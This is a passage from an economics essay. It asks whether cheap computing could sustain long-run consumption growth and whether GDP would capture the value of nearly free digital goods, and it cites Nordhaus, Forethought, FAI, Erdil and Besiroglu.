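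In the model behind Nordhaus's test of consumer spending, long-run growth depends on how readily people replace ordinary goods with computer-made ones. If they do so readily, and the amount of capital is fixed while computing keeps getting cheaper, consumption eventually grows as fast as computing improves. If the two kinds of goods are complements, growth fades, because continued demand for food and houses limits the growth of value just as scarce land limits production.

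Even the favourable case has a limit if value depends on computation. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of chips could double about 22 times and that of software about 40 times. If value rose in proportion to both, it could grow on a fixed supply of energy for about 2,100 years at 2 percent a year, but only about 160 years at 30 percent. This crude calculation generously assumes that doubling useful computation always doubles what people are willing to pay.

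FAI doubts that assumption, because human senses can take in only a limited amount. In a virtual world, someone could own a thousand cars for little more than the cost of electricity. Such people might be much better off, yet GDP could fall because they would hardly need to buy anything. Competition for status could instead raise measured GDP without making anyone better off.

Erdil and Besiroglu are less concerned that GDP will miss the gains. They cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014. That is weak evidence about an economy in which most goods are nearly free, but they also argue that GDP matters less than physical quantities such as energy use, computer chips and military strength, a view Binder shares. Better technology can get more out of a given supply of energy, but physical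 limits still apply to these quantities, even if they don't apply to value.
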